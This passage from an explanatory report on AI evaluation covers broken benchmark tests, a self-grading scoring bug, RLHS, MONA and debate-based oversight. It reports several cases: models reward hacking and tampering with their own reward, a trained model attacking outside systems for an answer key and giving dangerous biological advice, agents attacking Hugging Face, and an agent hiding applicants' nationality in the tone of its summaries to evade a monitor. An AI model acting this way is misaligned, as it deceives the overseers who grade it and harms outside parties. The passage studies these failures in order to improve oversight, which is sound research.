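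A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's reasoning recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes. The tests required that parameter but the problem statement did not, so they rejected competent fixes that lacked it and accepted one that relied on memory. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

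*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for incorrect patches that would pass the tests on 49 problems sampled from the same benchmark, and found one for 28.5% of them. Across 134 sets of results from leading models, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on these problems than on others that people had rated equally difficult. The models may have received credit for wrong fixes, or the problems with weak tests may be easier than their ratings suggest.

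OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the flaws were again overly strict tests or missing instructions, but human reviewers judged the main problem in 9.4% of tasks to be weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. A review led by AI agents found this in 4.1% of tasks, so the agents may have been worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

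### A check that graded its own answer

Even a correct rule can give wrong verdicts if the program applies it to the wrong data. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports such a fault in an evaluation that used tau-bench. To work out the expected result, tau-bench's scoring function resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and leaves it in that state. The first score is still right because the function has already recorded what the agent did, and tau-bench's own runner is unaffected. But Chen's software scored each run again after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. With this code, an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database comparison.

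Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 runs on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Of the 1,491 runs that failed on replay, 1,244 had originally passed, a false-pass rate of 83%. This is not far below the 92% rate for the lenient judge in Im's study, even though no language model graded Chen's runs.

The correction also changed the agents' ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest before the correction, at 98.0%, though its lead was within the margin of error. Afterwards it came third with about 64%, behind two Qwen models at 73.1% and 71.9%.

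A developer can catch many such faults by testing the check on known answers. A run that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and scoring the same run twice should give the same result. Chen planted seven kinds of fault in scoring functions, and eight tests like these detected 54 of 57 distinguishable cases. Chen wrote both the faults and the tests, so the detection rate for unforeseen faults could be much lower. Still, these tests take little effort, and one of them detects the fault that had inflated Chen's results.

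### Training on exploitable checks

A flawed test does more damage when its result is the reward. Suppose a test rejects every correct patch because it requires a function name the agent can't know, so honest attempts earn nothing. If one attempt in eight finds a way to fool the test, GRPO strongly reinforces it, as with the false booking claim earlier. A test that is too strict can therefore encourage cheating, even though its errors are false fails.

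For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 production training environments that the company knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, and the behaviour spread beyond the training tasks. In simulated security tests, it attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. One simulation was modelled on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous biological advice when that would satisfy a grader.

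The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misaligned action would score highly. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond the current task. The misbehaviour was therefore narrower than in an earlier result by MacDiarmid and colleagues. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another large training run, summarises that result as a spread to broader misalignment that included sabotage.

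The starting version of the model never made unauthorised attacks in these simulations, so the training evidently caused the change. The researchers conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training contributed to the real incidents. Ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of the problem, and a developer who tested the model only in situations without a grader would have seen nothing wrong.

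Keeping the checks sound takes continuous work. *Avalon-M1* reports that its training environments had been audited before the run but still needed 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. Some environments had exposed the answers, and others had included incomplete tasks. Public benchmarks have similar problems. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that Berkeley researchers built an agent that scored about 100% on six of them without solving any of the tasks.

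A judge can help protect a check by reading the agent's reasoning for signs that it is gaming the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. But the finding also suggests that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, and judges tend to accept an agent's account of its own work. The judge would also miss exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention.

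### Which outcomes a program can check

A program can check an outcome if it can read the result when it runs and the developer can say in advance which results are acceptable. The flight booking largely meets both conditions. A program can confirm that the customer has a reservation for the right route and date, and that no other reservation has changed. But the agent must not be able to alter the record without doing the task. If it can write directly to the reservations table, an entry there no longer shows that the airline has sold the customer a seat.

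The developer also has to decide how much variation to allow. A check that compares the whole database with one expected state catches an accidental cancellation, but also fails an agent that finds the customer a better flight, as Opus 4.5 did. A looser rule accepts the better flight, but also any damage the developer forgot to forbid.

Software is harder to check completely because tests run on only some of the possible inputs. Rajan's incorrect patches passed every test in the benchmark. In contract review, a program can confirm that a quoted clause appears in the contract, but deciding whether an illegal three-year term matters more than a semicolon requires judgment. For a market survey, a program can at least confirm that the cited sources exist.

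At the shared lake, a program given the fish stock and growth rate could compare the total catch with the number of fish that will grow back, and would flag the five agents' overfishing in the first month. Without those figures, it could flag the overfishing only after the stock fell.

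## What can anchor a judge when the outcome comes late or cannot be seen?

A judge with database access can look up the lake's current fish stock, but no tool can show it whether there will still be fish next year, because that outcome, w(t) in the earlier notation, doesn't exist yet when the judge gives its verdict.

The developer could postpone the verdict until the outcome is known, but if the results of each training step took a year to arrive, a run of 100 steps would take a century. Waiting can also be unsafe. In the constructed fishery, where five agents each take 12 tons a month, a judge that waited to see what happened to the lake would not fail their catches until month three, when the fish are already gone.

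If the judge doesn't wait for the outcome, it has to predict it, and the agent can influence the prediction. An agent that learns to make its plans sound promising will score well.

### Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*) is meant to give evaluators the benefit of hindsight without making them wait for the real outcome. After the agent gives its advice, a model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the agent.

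In the main experiment, a language model played a shopper who asked a chatbot for advice on three products, then bought one or none. The chatbot could see eight features of each product, such as a television's resolution, but the shopper had to ask about them. A simulation then revealed the outcome, for example that the new television lacked the 8K resolution the shopper needed. The model playing the shopper chose which of two such conversations it preferred only after seeing the outcomes, and the chatbot was trained on these preferences.

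An ordinary rating reflects the value the evaluator expects after hearing the agent's account. When the outcome is simulated, the expected value comes from a simulator that isn't given the conversation. The agent can still raise its rating by leading the shopper to a better choice, but it gains much less from making a bad choice sound good.

The researchers measured the true value of each purchase to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a $900 television would have done scored 0.6. When a small model trained on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of the purchases fell to −0.71. When it trained with simulated outcomes instead, the rating was 0.41 and the true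 value was 0.18.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
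|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had only those ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the true value of the purchase.

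### What anchors the simulator?

The simulator can help without being very accurate. The true value after training was 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, and 0.18 with a much larger simulator. *RLHS* explains that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts.

This removes one incentive, but training can still exploit a fixed error in the simulator. If one brand of television never breaks in the simulator but does in reality, the chatbot can earn better ratings by steering shoppers to that brand, even if it describes every product honestly. The simulator is then another proxy, like the reward models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied.

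The shopping experiments are also an easy case. The researchers invented the products, so their data already recorded whether a television had 8K resolution, even though the evaluator couldn't see it. The people in the study learned the truth from the researchers and never used the product. The results are good evidence that evaluators give better feedback once they know the outcome, but much weaker evidence that a model can predict outcomes that nobody knows yet.

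A simulation also has to end somewhere. Suppose each month counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. *RLHS* proves that stopping after N months changes the estimated difference between two agents by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible monthly rewards. The limit shrinks towards zero as N grows. With γ = 0.9 and N = 12, it is still a quarter of the largest difference there could be. The formula covers only the error from stopping early, and assumes that the simulation is otherwise right.

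Both problems arise at the lake. If all five agents take 12 tons a month, a correct simulation shows the judge that the lake empties in month three. But if the simulator assumes that the remaining fish triple each month instead of doubling, the 40 tons left after the first month grow back to the lake's limit of 100, and the simulated lake refills every month. And when each agent takes 12% of the stock, even a correct twelve-month simulation ends two months before the collapse. Someone has to count the real fish to discover the wrong growth rate, and run the simulation for longer to see the collapse.

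### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the outcome out of the reward, whereas hindsight simulation tries to bring it in. They are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through several steps that would not have earned it separately. A judge may find nothing wrong with any of the steps, and the overseer may not understand the strategy that connects them.

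In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

If the first step of a trick pays off ten steps later, training reinforces that first step. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful. The overseer can be a person or a model and can take as long as it needs, but must not base its approval on what the action led to.

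Farquhar and colleagues tested this with invented loan applications. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, first summarised an application. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application. It earned +1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't.

The researchers had deliberately biased the labels. An applicant's income and expenses predicted the label 70% of the time, but nationality predicted it every time, because the labels accepted all Welsh applicants and rejected all English ones. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision.

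The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the monitor penalised neither appreciably. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income.

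They made the same kind of change across the dataset, altering the nationality but keeping the rest of each application and its label. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. Both agents had trained with the same monitor and rewards, but under MONA the reward for the decision did not reinforce the way the agent had written the summary.

The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

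### What happens when approval depends on the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the approval by testing each summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone and matched the biased labels more often. Training one step at a time no longer prevented this, because the approval now contained the later reward.

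The MONA paper ranks possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest but most restrictive is an overseer who judges whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. The next is an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Traders in a prediction market may foresee more, but they could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. Approval based on simulated outcomes is riskier, and approval based on the full real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

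*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to explore this range in a simple game. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but its designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. The researchers reproduced the original result, in which agents block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. They also built several approval signals learned from data. A grid game can show how an incentive works, but it offers little guidance on how an overseer should assess a real agent's plan.

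### Should outcomes count towards the reward?

MONA seems to recommend against grounding verdicts in outcomes, and it conflicts most with hindsight simulation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight simulation can reduce flattery and false promises, but they warn that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step tricks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to use the overseer's foresight and deal with one-step deception by other means.

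In the loan experiment, the reward came from a biased label, so the agent learned to achieve the wrong outcome. Keeping that outcome out of the reward for the summary was clearly a good idea. There is less reason to withhold a measured outcome if it is what people really want and the agent can't tamper with it. An airline reservation nearly meets both conditions. Profit does not, even if the accounts are accurate, because an agent could make a profit by sending ransomware, an example from Farquhar and colleagues.

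Approval can also be wrong, because the overseer, like any other judge, predicts from a limited view. A MONA agent provably has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval. MONA would do little for the shoppers if the chatbot is rated at the end of one conversation and training treats that conversation as one step, because a lie about a television's resolution would then be a one-step trick.

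MONA can also reduce performance. If the overseer's approval exactly matched the future value of each action under the best possible strategy, the agent would learn that strategy. If it matched the value of handing the task to a particular expert after each action, the agent would do at least as well as that expert. Real overseers are less accurate, and will sometimes withhold approval from an excellent move because they don't understand it. The Go program AlphaGo made such a move against Lee Sedol in 2016, and it looked like a blunder to top players.

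One compromise is to keep outcomes out of the rewards but use them to check the overseer. A developer could compare last year's approvals with what happened, then correct the overseer's mistakes before the next training run. This would improve the overseer's foresight, but it could also slowly bring back the trick. An overseer who learned that gloomy summaries often come before "correct" rejections might start approving them. The developer would need to understand why an action had worked before teaching the overseer to approve it.

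Farquhar and colleagues advised against training 2025 systems with MONA because unexpected strategies could still do only limited harm. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 weakens that reason, although it is unclear whether MONA would have prevented it.

### Short-sighted agents at the lake

The same five agents now each take a sustainable 10 tons a month from the full lake. Under MONA, each agent's reward is the tons it catches plus the overseer's approval. In the first month, one agent considers taking 12 tons. The extra 2 tons would leave 48 tons in the lake instead of 50, and the stock would regrow to 96.

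How much approval the agent should lose depends on how the group responds. If the group takes half of whatever the lake holds, its catch falls from 50 to 48 tons a month, a loss of 22 tons over the rest of the year. If everyone instead returns to the usual 10 tons, the shortfall doubles every month, the lake empties in month six, and the group loses 314 tons. If the overseer foresees either result and deducts the full loss, the deduction will easily outweigh the agent's gain of 2 tons. An overseer who looks only a month ahead will see a lake that is 96% full and may deduct nothing.

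Without the approval, an agent that learns only from this month's catch will take as much as it can. The agents in the energy experiment drained their reserve in a similar way, although nobody had trained them with MONA. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe them as behaving like "impatient optimisers".

The overseer also has to consider the whole group. An overseer who approves each agent's request separately, without knowing how many others there are, is in the same position as the constructed judge. MONA's proof concerns one agent's incentive to set up its own later rewards, and it doesn't cover harm that several agents cause together. Farquhar and colleagues tested two agents bidding in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents didn't settle into collusion under either method, so the test was inconclusive.

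### Debate and critique

If the judge has to predict the outcome, another model might help it predict better. Two models can debate in front of the judge, or one model can critique an answer. The hope in both cases is that the judge can recognise an error when it is pointed out, even if it couldn't have found the error alone.

At the lake, one model might defend the 12-ton catch as the agreed equal share. Its opponent could reply that five such catches make 60 tons, more than half of the 100 tons in the lake. The judge can check this without knowing anything about fish. But if the models disagree about how fast the fish breed, the model that is wrong may argue better, so the judge needs data on breeding.

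Whether such help appears to work depends partly on what researchers compare it with. Early studies often compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Always believing this consultant makes a judge right only half the time, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added a harder comparison, open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. If the model is usually right, a judge can do well by always believing it.

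Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in *Confirmation Bias* that they and Kenton's team both found open consultancy hard to beat reliably. Recchia's team knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

Their main experiment had 106 participants answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that its answers were mostly but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

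Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without them got 74%. GPT-4 alone got 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

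In a smaller preliminary experiment that was closer to debate, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues didn't test longer debates, where each side can answer the other, and both models are now old. Their results are a reason for caution about simple forms of help for non-experts, but provide little evidence about what a full debate between current models could do.

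### Do tests with known answers carry over?

The experiments in this section all relied on answers that the researchers knew. The researchers had written the shoppers' product features and set the bias in the loan data, and experts had verified the answers about law and surgery. But these methods are meant to supervise agents when nobody knows the answer.

There is a reasonable case that these results carry over to questions nobody can answer, because the judge in such an experiment doesn't know the answer either. If a method helps judges in several unrelated subjects, and keeps helping as the questions get harder, it would be surprising if it stopped helping when the researchers didn't know the answers.

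However, a method can pass these tests for a reason that doesn't carry over to questions the person can't answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. An assistant gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the assistant on the others, the pair scores 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 82%. This is better than either scores alone, even though the person hasn't caught any of the assistant's errors on the unfamiliar questions.

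Recchia and colleagues think this happened in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues described earlier, where people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either did alone. On the general knowledge questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the assistant when they got the answer right (4.5 on average, against 5.6 when they got it wrong), and did best when they sent none. This is suggestive, but harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. There was no such pattern on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, and the strategy would have been of little use there.

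A judge's overall accuracy can hide the difference between checking answers and copying them. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions in the main experiment, so a participant who accepted every answer would score 36. A participant who caught 6 of the 12 errors but wrongly rejected 6 correct answers would also score 36. The first has a false-pass rate of 100% and the second 50%, and only the second would be any use against a model that had started to mislead people. Researchers can see the difference by reporting results separately for the questions the model got wrong.

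The choice of questions is a further difficulty. If a question has a known answer, someone was able to settle it, so an honest debater can usually point to a statute, a passage or a calculation. When the question is whether a new fishing plan will ruin a lake in ten years, the deciding evidence may not exist, so an honest debater has less to show the judge and a dishonest one is less likely to be caught.

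When an outcome comes late, researchers can still test the judge against it. They can record the judge's predictions and score them when the results arrive, or give the judge old cases with the endings hidden. Using old cases is faster, but the model may remember the endings from its training data. Some outcomes never become visible, such as whether a market survey missed an important competitor that nobody ever identified. For these, a developer can only test the judge on similar questions with known answers, and the test is less informative the more those questions differ from the original.

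A simulated lake would be a good place to compare these methods, because researchers can run it as many times as they want and see how each run ends. But a judge could predict every outcome in the simulation correctly and still be wrong about a real lake where the fish breed more slowly than the simulated ones.
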